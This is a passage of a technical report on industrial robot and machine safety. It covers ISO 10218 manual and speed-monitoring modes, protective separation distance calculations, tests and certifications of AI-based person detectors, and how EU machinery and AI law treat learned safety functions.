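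DGUV thinks an arm moving at 250 mm/s will generally do no worse than bump someone, but wants a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear something. At 250 mm/s, a 5 cm gap between the gripper and a fixture closes in 0.2 s, before most people with a hand in the gap can react.

It also matters which point on the robot the limit applies to. DGUV gives the limit for the flange that holds the tool. Doosan Robotics' *Manual Mode* applies it to the tool centre point, a point on the tool that someone has to enter in the settings. If the gripper reaches 60 cm from the wrist's axis and someone enters 20 cm, the controller monitors a point that moves a third as fast as the tip when only the wrist turns, so the tip could move at 750 mm/s without the monitored point exceeding the limit. Both channels would use the same wrong number, as with the wrong pulse count on a mobile robot, and only a test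 with the real tool would reveal the error.

On Doosan's robots, the limit does not apply while someone guides the arm by hand. The limits in the robot's safety settings apply instead. Doosan also makes the enabling switch optional, depending on the risk assessment.

### What changed in the 2025 edition

The 2011 edition generally required PL d with Category 3 for the safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition lists the functions one by one with a default level for each. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives these examples from Part 2:

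| Safety function | Status | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | mandatory | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | conditional | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |

A builder can adopt the default level or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but the contents list of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) marks it as normative, which makes it part of the requirements.

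For a technician inside the fence, the most important change concerns the monitoring of the speed limit. DGUV explains that the older edition allowed robots whose safety control did not monitor the 250 mm/s limit, so the technician had to rely on the enabling switch alone. If a software error drove the arm at 1.5 m/s, it could travel the 105 cm calculated above before stopping. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft with two of the automation company's safety specialists, reports that Class II robots must now have safe speed monitoring in this mode. The published list confirms that reduced speed is a mandatory safety function.

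IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains that a robot's mass, force and maximum speed determine its class. Class I is for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions. Class II covers most industrial robots.

KEBA also reports that a robot maker can omit the Category 3 architecture if the PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is stricter than PL d alone and corresponds to about four dangerous failures a year in 1,000 robots running day and night. KEBA's specialists ask whether single-channel safety systems will now appear in robotics.

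Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from just a few in 2011. Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group and works for Universal Robots, expects every manufacturer to have gaps to close. They have little time left in Europe, where conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by March 2027, according to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 1. The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The Slovak edition also links the clause on modes to the directive's requirement on mode selection, so a robot maker that follows the clause is presumed to meet that requirement.

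### Exceeding the limit in manual high-speed mode

A program that works at 250 mm/s can fail at full speed, for instance because a box swings or slips in the gripper. Manual high-speed mode (T2) lets a technician watch the program run at up to its operating speed with the gate open.

The technician would have little chance of reacting in time, so safety in this mode depends on where the technician stands. DGUV requires a protected position with at least 0.5 m between the fence and the robot, which can be achieved, for example, by restricting the arm's range of motion. If several robots in a cell run in this mode at once, their ranges may overlap, and each operator needs a safe place to stand. DGUV also requires skilled staff.

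The technician still has to hold both the enabling switch and the hold-to-run control, and select the high speed with an additional button. The selection lapses if nobody presses the enabling switch for five minutes. DGUV does not count this timer as a safety function, so it needs no PL. It mainly prevents someone from picking up the pendant after a break without realising that the high speed is still on.

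Universal Robots' *Three Position* describes a similar arrangement on a current robot. High speed is available only in manual mode with a three-position enabling device configured, and the user must enter the safety password to allow it. The speed limit returns to 250 mm/s after the device has gone unused for five minutes. The older manual on ManualsLib is stricter, restricting high-speed manual mode to trained staff who know the risks and stating that it is not available in the United States or Canada.

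### Speed that depends on distance

Manual modes protect someone who has chosen to work beside the robot and is holding a switch, but not a worker who walks up to an arm in automatic mode to collect a damaged box. A fence normally keeps that worker out. If there is no fence, the builder can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the person's distance from the arm, and the arm slows down or stops depending on that distance.

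The arm may keep moving only while the person is farther away than the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives this distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped,
- S_r is how far the robot moves towards the person before it starts braking,
- S_s is how far the robot moves towards the person while braking,
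- C is how far a body part can get into the monitored space before the sensor detects it,
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Unless the system measures the person's speed, the builder assumes the person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. ISO moved most of the specification into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, which has a mandatory annex on this distance.

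Suppose the palletiser's arm moves towards a worker at 1.5 m/s. The sensors and controller take 0.2 s to react, and the arm then needs 0.4 s to stop at a steady deceleration of 3.75 m/s². Let C be 0.20 m, Z_d 0.10 m and Z_r 0.02 m. Then

S_h = 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.96 m

S_r = 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m

S_s = 1.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.30 m

S_p = 0.96 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 1.88 m

The person's own movement, which the fields of mobile robots leave out, accounts for half of this distance.

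A slower arm needs less distance, partly because it stops sooner and gives the person less time to approach:

| Arm speed | Person walks | Arm moves while reacting | Arm moves while braking | C, Z_d and Z_r | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.32 m | 1.88 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.20 m | 0.13 m | 0.32 m | 1.40 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.43 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 m | 0.32 m | 0.81 m |

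To avoid unnecessary stops, the arm has to start slowing down before the person comes within 1.88 m. The arm and the person get 62 cm closer in the 0.2 s the arm takes to respond, so the controller must send the command while the person is still 2.5 m away. If the command is late, the safety function stops the arm.

Even at very low speed, the arm in this example needs 64 cm of separation, because the person can walk 32 cm during the reaction time. The arm must stand still if the person is any closer. A technician in manual mode can have a hand right next to an arm moving at 250 mm/s, whereas distance monitoring would require 81 cm at that speed. Working at closer range in automatic mode requires another method, such as limiting the arm's force so that contact does not injure anyone.

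### Fixed zones and moving zones

The simplest version of this monitoring uses fixed zones. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a radar sensor that slows the robot when a person is in a warning zone and stops it when a person is in a hazard zone. The builder can work out both zones in advance and test them, much like the protective fields of a mobile robot. But the zones have to allow for the worst case, with the arm stretched out and moving towards the person, even when the arm is actually on the far side of the cell.

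A system can instead calculate the distance continuously from the positions of the arm and the person. Veo Robotics, an American company, explained in The Robot Report that its system does this using the robot's state, people's locations and the system's delays. The company's *FreeMove® Advantages* adds that the system calculates where the robot could move next and signals it to stop if it is too close to someone. This requires predicting the robot's movements but not the person's. The robot's movements follow from its mechanics and control program, and its maker can measure how it stops. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has a mandatory annex on how to make these measurements.

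### When the sensor misses the person

The formula is only useful if the sensor has detected the person. If a stack of boxes hides a worker from the sensor, the system registers an empty cell and the arm keeps moving at 1.5 m/s. At that speed, it would hit the worker with 36 times the kinetic energy it would have at 250 mm/s, and it would not stop after the impact unless the robot also detects collisions.

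If the worker steps out from behind the boxes 0.9 m from the arm and walks towards it, the arm is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when they meet, even if the sensor detects them immediately. An error in the measured distance is also dangerous. If the sensor places an approaching person half a metre too far away, the arm starts to stop when the person is already half a metre too close, and hits them at about 0.4 m/s. The allowance Z_d in the example covers an error of only 10 cm.

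These errors are hard to notice in operation. Each pallet that passes a muted light curtain tests the muting sensors, but an empty cell is a normal reading for a distance sensor, which gives the same reading when it misses a person. A designer can have the system check that the sensor still detects known objects, such as the floor and the fence posts, and treat any space hidden from the sensor as occupied. Veo Robotics used two imagers in each sensor to validate every pixel, and had a safety processor check the computer's two main boards. This catches faults in one of the two channels, but dark cloth that reflects too little light for one imager may also reflect too little for the other.

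Such missed detections do not count towards the PFH. If people approached the arm 100 times a day in each of 1,000 cells, a sensor that missed one approach in a million would miss about 36 a year. A PFH of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, the figure for one recently certified system, corresponds to only 1.5 dangerous failures a year in 1,000 systems. The miss rate is invented, but it illustrates how even a very good detector could account for most of the risk.

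### The SR-1 system

The system with this PFH is the SR-1 from Sensory Robotics, a startup in Cincinnati. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), the company's launch announcement, describes sensors and software that a factory adds to an existing industrial robot. The sensors measure distance by time of flight, which is how long light takes to reach an object and return. The robot runs at full speed when the area is clear, slows down as a person approaches and stops "if someone or something gets too close".

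The testing organisation UL certified the system for the United States and Canada under UL 1740, its standard for robots, and validated it to PL d, Category 3. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that this took 20 months and that the assessment covered what happens when a sensor, controller or safety function fails.

As with a certified light curtain, the builder still has to validate the finished cell, because the stop also depends on the robot's control system and brakes. Similarly, ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition because only an application can be validated as collaborative.

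The publicity goes further. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) concludes that "the fence line is safe to come down". But a fence also stops a box that flies out of the gripper, which no distance sensor can do. Robotics and Automation News reports that the system works with no restrictions on payload, reach or speed. That may be true of the device, but heavier loads still need more room. If a heavy load doubled the stopping time in the example to 0.8 s, the separation distance would grow from 1.88 m to 2.82 m, and the fenceless cell could take up more floor than a fenced one.

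It is less clear how reliably the SR-1 detects people. The launch announcement gives no miss rate and does not mention IEC 61496, the standard for devices that detect people, though the SR-1 may have been tested against it. *Episode 140* of the Manufacturing Matters podcast, with the company's chief operating officer, advertises "100% human detection coverage", which may refer to the area the sensors cover.

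It is also unclear from the announcement whether the detection uses a trained model. The system may not need one, because measured distances and fixed rules are enough if it treats everything except the robot and known parts of the cell as a person. The phrase "someone or something" would fit such a design.

The company is working on predicting how people will move, but apparently for a different product, SR-Insight. A $200,000 grant is helping to develop motion-prediction technology for it from two University of Cincinnati researchers. The podcast's summary describes SR-Insight as a data layer on top of the core safety system, with productivity dashboards and ergonomics analysis. The University of Cincinnati suggests that the technology could also improve the SR-1. If a prediction allowed the arm to move faster near a person, it would become part of the trigger, and the present certificate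 would not automatically cover it. The SR-1 is good evidence that a 3D sensor can control a robot's speed at PL d, but what the company has published does not show that it is a certified learned trigger.

In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, the chief executive of Sonair, which makes ultrasonic safety sensors, recommends keeping the certified, deterministic channel independent of any probabilistic perception, so that an AI failure cannot affect the safety function. Others want to use a learned model in that channel, and the University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* outlines how neural networks could measure the separation between robots and people.

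### A deliberate act and a continuous measurement

In manual mode, a technician deliberately relaxes the protection by turning a key, picking up the pendant and squeezing a switch. The arm loses permission to move as soon as the technician releases the switch or clenches it. When a worker walks up to an unfenced arm, a sensor controls the arm's speed without any decision by the worker, who may not know this is happening.

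A false signal from the mode selector is often harmless. If it wrongly indicates manual mode during production, the arm stops because nobody is holding the enabling switch. If it wrongly indicates automatic mode while a technician is inside, the open gate stops the arm. This second error is dangerous if the gate is closed with the technician still inside, which is a good reason for the technician to take the key in. With distance monitoring, a false detection also only slows or stops the arm, but if the system misses a person, there is no gate or enabling switch to stop it.

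The two triggers also differ in how often they can go wrong. A technician might change the mode ten times a day, while a sensor that measures 20 times a second makes 1.7 million measurements a day, each of which can allow the arm to keep its speed. A single bad measurement does little harm if the next one corrects it, but the same error can recur in every measurement while a person stands behind a stack of boxes or wears cloth that the sensor barely detects.

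Still, continuous measurement protects people whom a deliberate act, such as holding an enabling switch, does not. The switch cannot detect a second person who has followed the technician into the cell. The light curtain at the ice cream factory could not detect the operator once he had walked past it, but a sensor that monitored the whole hoist area might have detected him and kept the hoist from rising. A builder can combine an enabling switch with continuous measurement by leaving the distance sensors on in manual high-speed mode and excluding only the technician's protected position, so that the arm still stops if anyone else comes near.

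## AI person detectors that have been certified or tested for machine safety

A sensor that measures distance can protect people without recognising them, because it can treat anything unexpected in the cell as a person. An ordinary camera image contains no distances, so software has to recognise the person in it. Developers usually train a neural network to do this with thousands of images in which someone has drawn a box around every person. The network then draws boxes on new images and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only boxes that score above a threshold the developer sets count as people. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed people but increases false alarms.

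Engineers can check a muting sequence against a written rule, but an AI person detector has no written rule for what a person looks like, so they have to test it on people. The value of a good test result depends on what the machine does with the detector's output. Some systems add protection by stopping the machine when they detect a person, while others remove protection by switching off a safeguard when they detect nobody.

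### Detectors that stop a machine or warn its driver

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor with a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, is the clearest case of a certified learned detector. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), an announcement by its manufacturer, Invanta, calls it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified. When NeuraSafe detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator with lights and sound. Invanta's customers have used its sensors around presses, crushers and robot lines where fences, laser systems or radar were not enough.

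Personnel detection on a mobile robot and the speed limit on most robot arms both need PL d, so SIL 1 is too low for either. The announcement does not name the certifier or give a miss rate. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

The consequences of a missed detection depend on which of NeuraSafe's three actions is in use. If the sensor misses someone beside a running press, the press keeps running. If it misses someone inside a stopped machine, the machine can start, as the hoist did at the ice cream factory. If the sensor only gives warnings, the operator can still look for people.

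A SIL may reveal little about how often a fault-free network misses a kneeling worker. German accident insurers have a separate test for this. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), known as GS-BAU-71, applies to cameras on construction and farm machines that distinguish people from objects by their shape. The required action is a warning to the driver, and the principles set no PL or SIL. The machine stands still while testers place people and a cylinder around it:

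| Test | Minimum positions | Variations | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 20 | standing or kneeling, facing different ways, with and without high-visibility clothing and helmet | a warning every time |
| Person about one-third hidden | 10 | upright, facing different ways, with and without high-visibility clothing and helmet | a warning every time |
| Cylinder 80 to 100 cm tall | 10 | with and without a high-visibility cover | never detected as a person |

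The closest positions are within 1 m of the machine, and the farthest are at least 10 m from the sensor. The light may range from 50 lux (a dim corridor) to 80,000 lux (bright sunshine). The camera must detect a person within 300 ms, during which a machine reversing at 2 m/s travels 60 cm.

The test includes at least 60 trials with a person, counting only positions and clothing. A detector that missed one person in 50 at random would have about a 30% chance of passing all 60. The test also excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke, and its list of postures does not include lying down. A pass is therefore good evidence that the camera detects ordinary, mostly visible people in clear air. It is weaker evidence that the camera would detect people on a dusty demolition site, and the test does not cover a moving machine.

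The cylinder test is unusual for a safety device. A light curtain works correctly when it stops a machine for a barrel, but a driver who hears an alarm for every barrel will soon ignore it. Manufacturers promote learned detection partly for this reason. ifm's *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection*, a notice about its own product, claims that combining AI with a 3D sensor virtually eliminates false alarms because the system can distinguish a person from a pile of earth.

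Manufacturers also have a financial reason to take the test, because BG BAU, the construction industry's insurer, requires a pass for its work safety awards. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA* advertises, under one heading, both a deep-learning camera's certification to GS-BAU-70 and its eligibility for funding. GS-BAU-70 contains the broader principles that GS-BAU-71 builds on.

### How often a detector misses people

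The most detailed published figures come from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. Its *PROTECT* describes a prototype with cameras around a robot arm. The arm runs at full speed when people are far away, slows down when the system detects someone in a middle zone, and stops when the system detects someone close by. The prototype has no certificate, and the institute calls the safety of AI components an open issue. The institute discussed the project with industry and representatives of the TÜV testing organisations at a workshop in late 2025.

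In the related white paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) tested person detection on images from their own lab, where three ceiling cameras recorded a robot arm and the people around it from different angles. The researchers marked people 7,532 times in 2,520 test frames, and the system missed 1,897 of these, or 25%. They had deliberately included hard cases, such as fully covered people and people hidden behind boxes they were carrying. The miss rate in an ordinary shift would probably be much lower, but the paper does not estimate it.

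The misses fell into three groups: people partly or fully hidden, people in unusual poses such as bending down to tie a shoe, and people whose clothing, such as a fire protection suit, changed their appearance. Training images mostly show people standing or walking, which helps explain the misses in unusual poses.

Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for PL b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They proposed combining several consecutive frames, so that the system misses a person only if it misses them in every frame. With a miss rate of 0.2518 per frame, they looked for the smallest n that satisfies

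0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

Nine frames are needed, giving a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. According to the paper, this works only if the errors are statistically independent. They would not be for someone tying a shoe, because nine consecutive frames of that person look almost the same. If the network misses the person in the first frame, it will probably miss them in the other eight too.

The comparison also mixes two units, since the left side is a probability per group of nine frames and the limit for PL b is a frequency per hour. If people approached the arm 100 times a day and one group of nine frames decided each approach, the detector would miss about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ approaches per hour, which is above the limit even with independent errors. With ten approaches a day, the rate would be well below the limit.

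Waiting for nine frames at 30 frames per second takes 0.3 s, which the builder has to add to the reaction time in case only the last frame shows the person. For the palletiser's arm at 1.5 m/s, this would increase the separation distance from 1.88 m to 2.81 m. Counting a person as present after a detection in any one of the nine frames also makes false alarms more likely. If 1% of frames contained a false detection, and these were independent, almost 9% of the nine-frame groups would contain at least one.

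### Detectors that relax protection

PROTECT also distinguishes people from automated guided vehicles, so the arm can keep its full speed when only a vehicle comes near. A light curtain would stop the arm for both. The dangerous error is to mistake a person for part of a vehicle, for example when someone walks close behind one.

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) describes a prototype that recognises faces rather than only detecting people. It is a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with supervisors from the research institute RISE. When the system recognises an authorised worker, it unlocks the gate to a rotating machine and puts the machine in a low-energy mode. The students' risk assessment set a target of PL c for the recognition and the unlocking, but the prototype was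 not certified.

The network was trained on 1,800 images in four classes, one for each of three people and one for "unknown". The better versions classified about 97.5% of the test images correctly. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, with the same faces in the same surroundings, so the figure does not show how the system would respond to a stranger. The "unknown" class consisted of backgrounds, objects and noise. The network must assign every image to one of its four classes, and Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that this design can assign high confidence to an unknown person.

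The gate unlocks only at a confidence of at least 0.95 and stays locked if the system fails. The students aimed to accept at most 1% of unauthorised people, but the system can check more than ten images a second for up to 15 s, and each image gives a stranger another chance to get in. If each image of a stranger had an independent 1% chance of acceptance, and one acceptance were enough to open the gate, 150 images would let the stranger in 78% of the time. In PROTECT, by contrast, extra frames gave the system more chances to detect a person and stop the arm.

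The design closest to muting comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which published it in June 2026 as part of its Halos safety platform. Autonomous forklifts often crawl or stop inside lorry trailers because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras mounted in the building monitor the loading area, a neural network tracks people and forklifts, and a controller decides whether to mute the forklift's own safety system.

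According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the controller mutes the forklift's safety system if the forklift is in the trailer and there are no people in the trailer or in the restricted area near its entrance. Otherwise, it switches the safety system back on. The controller counts the people in the trailer by adding one whenever the cameras detect a person crossing a virtual line into the trailer and subtracting one whenever they detect a person coming out.

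A single error in this count can last a long time. Suppose two workers walk into the trailer close together and the network registers them as one person, raising the count to one. When the first worker leaves, the count returns to zero, and the forklift can drive in with its safety system muted while the second worker is still inside. The light curtain at the ice cream factory had the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* says that cameras also monitor the trailer's interior, which could reveal the second worker, but the guide's rule uses the count to determine whether anyone is inside.

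TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, the plan for how the system should achieve safety. The inspection does not certify a finished product, and NVIDIA's description gives no miss rate. The final decision runs on a separate processor suitable for functions up to SIL 3, which helps ensure that the controller applies the rule correctly but does not make the count more accurate. A site that wanted to exceed 0.3 m/s in the trailer, the limit for muted detection in the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, would have to show that the cameras could replace the truck's own detection.

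### Checks during operation

Camera systems need to detect when their images become unreliable. NVIDIA's monitor checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, such as when a light fails or steam drifts past a camera. In each case, the controller switches the forklift's safety system back on. After a fault in the safety chain, such as missing or late messages, the controller keeps the safety system on until an external controller requests a release and all faults have cleared.

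A safety controller from LUIS Technology monitors the video signal and the AI in the company's camera in real time, and the camera can also detect dirt on its lens. The company describes the architecture as "certifiable" under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, but this does not mean it has been certified. GS-BAU-71 requires that the driver can clearly tell when person detection has stopped working.

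These checks mainly find broken equipment and poor images. They may not react to a sharp, well-lit image of a person in a pose that the network does not recognise. The Fraunhofer researchers therefore added conventional motion detection, which works without recognising people. It can detect a walking person in a fire protection suit, but it may miss someone crouching still to tie a shoe. It also reacts to guided vehicles, and the system must again rely on the network to classify that movement as harmless and keep the arm at full speed.

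### Why a certificate for stopping does not cover muting

A certificate or test result applies to a particular use. The table compares what each system does and what happens when it makes its most dangerous error.

| System | Action | Result of a dangerous error | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invanta's NeuraSafe | person detected: stop, block start or warn | machine runs or can start | SIL 1, certifier not named |
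| Camera that passes GS-BAU-71 | person detected: warn driver | driver gets no warning | DGUV Test, no PL or SIL |
| PROTECT | person detected: slow or stop arm; vehicle detected: keep speed | arm keeps its speed near a person | none, PL b as target in the white paper |
| Chalmers prototype | authorised face recognised: unlock gate | stranger can enter | none, PL c as target |
| NVIDIA's forklift design | nobody detected: mute onboard safety system | forklift drives near a person without it | TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept |

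Suppose someone steps in front of a forklift ten times a day. The forklift's scanner misses one person in 100,000, and a camera misses one in 1,000. These rates are invented, and this example assumes the errors are independent. The scanner alone would miss someone about once in 27 years. If the camera can also stop the forklift, both would miss the same person only about once in 27,000 years. But if the camera mutes the scanner whenever it detects nobody, every camera miss leaves someone unprotected, which would happen almost four times a year.

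A camera that only adds stops to a complete safety function can be an ordinary component, because the function meets its PL without it. If it mutes the function, it becomes part of that function and needs a matching grade, just as muting sensors count towards the PL of the stop they suspend. A SIL 1 camera therefore could not, on its own, mute a PL d function such as a truck's personnel detection.

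Some of the evidence from the original assessment would still be useful. If a sensor switches its output off whenever it detects a person or its own fault, a builder could wire that output so that muting is possible only while the output is on. A broken cable would then restore protection. But the original assessment would not have covered how well the sensor detects people in the new place. GS-BAU-71 tests the detection of people who are about one-third hidden, but a worker behind a stack of boxes in a trailer may be completely hidden. An assessor would also have to consider how long protection takes to return. If the cameras, network and controller together need half a second, a forklift moving at 2 m/s travels 1 m in that time.

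The detection threshold might also differ when a camera mutes a scanner instead of adding stops. A camera that adds stops is useful even if it occasionally mistakes a coat on a hook for a person and stops the machine. A camera that mutes a scanner is useful only while it detects no one in the area, so every false alarm reduces the benefit and gives the operator a reason to raise the threshold, which makes the camera miss more people. The certificate would have to specify the threshold, or it could end up covering a different setting from the one in use.

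A detector that only stops the machine can carry the same risk as one that mutes a scanner. If a factory replaces the fence around a robot with a camera, the robot keeps moving as long as the camera detects nobody, and nothing else stops it if the camera misses someone. The description "detects people and stops the machine" fits both this camera and one used alongside a fence, so a buyer also needs to know what other protection the certification was based on.

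### Sensors with SIL 2 or PL d

No manufacturer appears to have announced a SIL 2 or PL d certificate for a person detector that it describes as learned. The systems that have reached SIL 2 or PL d seem to rely on measured distances. NVIDIA's partner Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is developing a system to detect people, but as of June 2026 the system had not yet gone through final third-party certification.

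Machine Design reported in June 2026 that Sonair's 3D ultrasonic sensor had been certified. The sensor meets SIL 2 and PL d, with a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or at most about 1.3 dangerous failures a year in 1,000 sensors. It sends out sound and calculates the distance to an object from the echo's return time, without having to distinguish a person from a pallet. Sonair's chief executive contrasts the certified, deterministic channel with probabilistic perception, which strongly suggests that the detection is not learned. The company describes the sensor as "first of its kind", according to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026).

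The SR-1 from Sensory Robotics also has PL d, though it is unclear whether any part of it is learned. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026) describes SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D time-of-flight camera that has reached PL c.

These sensors can also miss people, for instance when soft clothing absorbs the sound or dark cloth absorbs the light. But their failures depend on physical properties such as size, distance and reflectivity, which a tester can vary one at a time. A neural network's failures can depend on combinations of pose, clothing and background, which are much harder to list in advance.

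### Whether learned perception belongs in the safety path

Some engineers want to keep learned models out of the safety function. Michael Bearman takes this position in the title of his contributed article for EHS Today, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). As mentioned earlier, Sonair's chief executive wants the certified channel to be independent of any AI. Sonair sells a sensor for that channel, so the advice suits its business, but the same reasoning applies whichever company's sensor is used.

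NVIDIA argues that traditional safety measures, designed for structured environments, no longer work as robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Fraunhofer IKS says PROTECT surpasses light barriers. Both have an interest in this view, because NVIDIA sells the computers that run such detectors and the Fraunhofer institutes are looking for industrial partners. NVIDIA also runs the laboratory that inspects how customers integrate its platform, before an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland certifies the finished system. The president of ANSI says in Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety* that the laboratory's accreditation confirms its competence and impartiality.

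Their technical case has some merit. A 2D scanner monitors only one plane and reacts to a trailer wall as it would to a person. A camera above the area can cover whole bodies and see behind obstacles that block the robot's own sensors. Fewer false stops could also make people less tempted to defeat a safeguard.

3D distance sensors can cover whole bodies without machine learning, so the need for whole-body coverage supports better sensors in general. A learned detector adds the ability to distinguish a person from a wall, a vehicle or a pile of earth. This mainly helps a machine keep running where a simpler sensor would have stopped it, which is also where a mistake is most dangerous.

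The published evidence does not show whether learned detectors miss fewer people than 2D scanners, because none of these sources reports a test of both on the same people in the same places. Fraunhofer's 25% comes from deliberately hard images. A scanner near the floor would probably detect many of the people in them, including the one tying a shoe, but might miss others hidden behind a pallet. A fair comparison would count both misses and unnecessary stops.

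The two sides disagree less about detectors that only add protection. If a learned detector signals a forklift to slow down for someone behind a rack, and the certified scanner still stops the forklift on its own, the setup keeps the independent channel that Sonair's chief executive wants and adds the wider view that NVIDIA wants. But the forklift would still stop for trailer walls, so the setup would not provide the faster loading that NVIDIA designed its system for.

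## What EU law and functional-safety standards ask of learned safety functions

Suppose the maker of the palletiser wants to replace its four muting sensors with a camera and a neural network. When the network recognises a load approaching the opening, the control system mutes the light curtain. The maker trains the network, then fixes its parameters so that it no longer learns, and plans to sell the machine in the EU from 2027.

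The sale will fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (IBF Solutions) gives this corrected date.

### Which products need an outside assessor

Most machine makers will still be able to declare conformity themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. For products in its Part A, a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a member state has designated, must always take part. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, gives six categories. Four are mechanical products such as vehicle servicing lifts, and two concern machine learning:

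- Item 5 covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
- Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has sold separately, "in respect only of those systems".

If the palletiser's maker buys a finished recognition camera, item 5 could apply, and the camera's supplier would need the certificate. If the maker trains the network in-house, item 6 could apply. The notified body would then assess the muting system but not the lifting gear, which the maker's own declaration would still cover.

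The maker can choose between three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the maker then builds further machines to match. In a unit verification, the notified body examines a single machine, which suits a one-off line. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system. After a type examination, the maker must inform the notified body of changes that could affect conformity. Retraining the network would almost certainly be such a change.

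The regulation also has criteria for changing the list. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both of these further conditions currently apply to learned safety functions. If harmonised standards came to cover them, the Commission could move the two items to Part B, which already includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the maker of a Part B product may declare conformity without a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

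A factory might instead retrofit the network to an old palletiser. It takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". A change to the guarding qualifies if the original maker did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for extra guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system. A retrofit that included a scanner to compensate for the network's errors would probably qualify. A factory that swapped the sensors and decided that no further protection was necessary could argue that its change did not qualify, even though its machine might be more dangerous.

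### Whether a muting trigger ensures a safety function

Items 5 and 6 apply only to systems that ensure safety functions. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The palletiser's network seems to meet this definition, although its maker could argue that the curtain protects people and the network only keeps the line running. The network would determine when the curtain can stop the machine, and muting the curtain for a person would increase the risk considerably.

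Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can endanger them when it "prevents a protective response". That description fits a false muting signal well. The draft also gives the example of a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot.

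However, the two laws define a safety component differently. The Machinery Regulation requires both that the component is meant to fulfil a safety function and that its failure endangers people, while the AI Act requires only one of these. If a supplier advertised the camera purely as a way to speed up production, the camera would still meet the AI Act's definition, but the supplier might dispute that item 5 of the Machinery Regulation applied.

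### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only models that keep learning in service, or also models that changed during training and then stayed fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the vast majority of deployed models are fixed after training.

Intertek favours the broader reading. It argues that the risk comes from how a model acquires its behaviour, because training produces complex decision boundaries that nobody programmed, and the model then has to respond to situations it has never encountered. Fixing the parameters does not change this, and Intertek gives the example of a frozen network that monitors manufacturing equipment for anomalies. The company sells assessments of AI systems, so the broader reading would bring it business, and it refers to "expert interpretations"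 without naming the experts. But its technical point is sound, because the palletiser's network could mistake a person for a load on its first day, without learning anything new.

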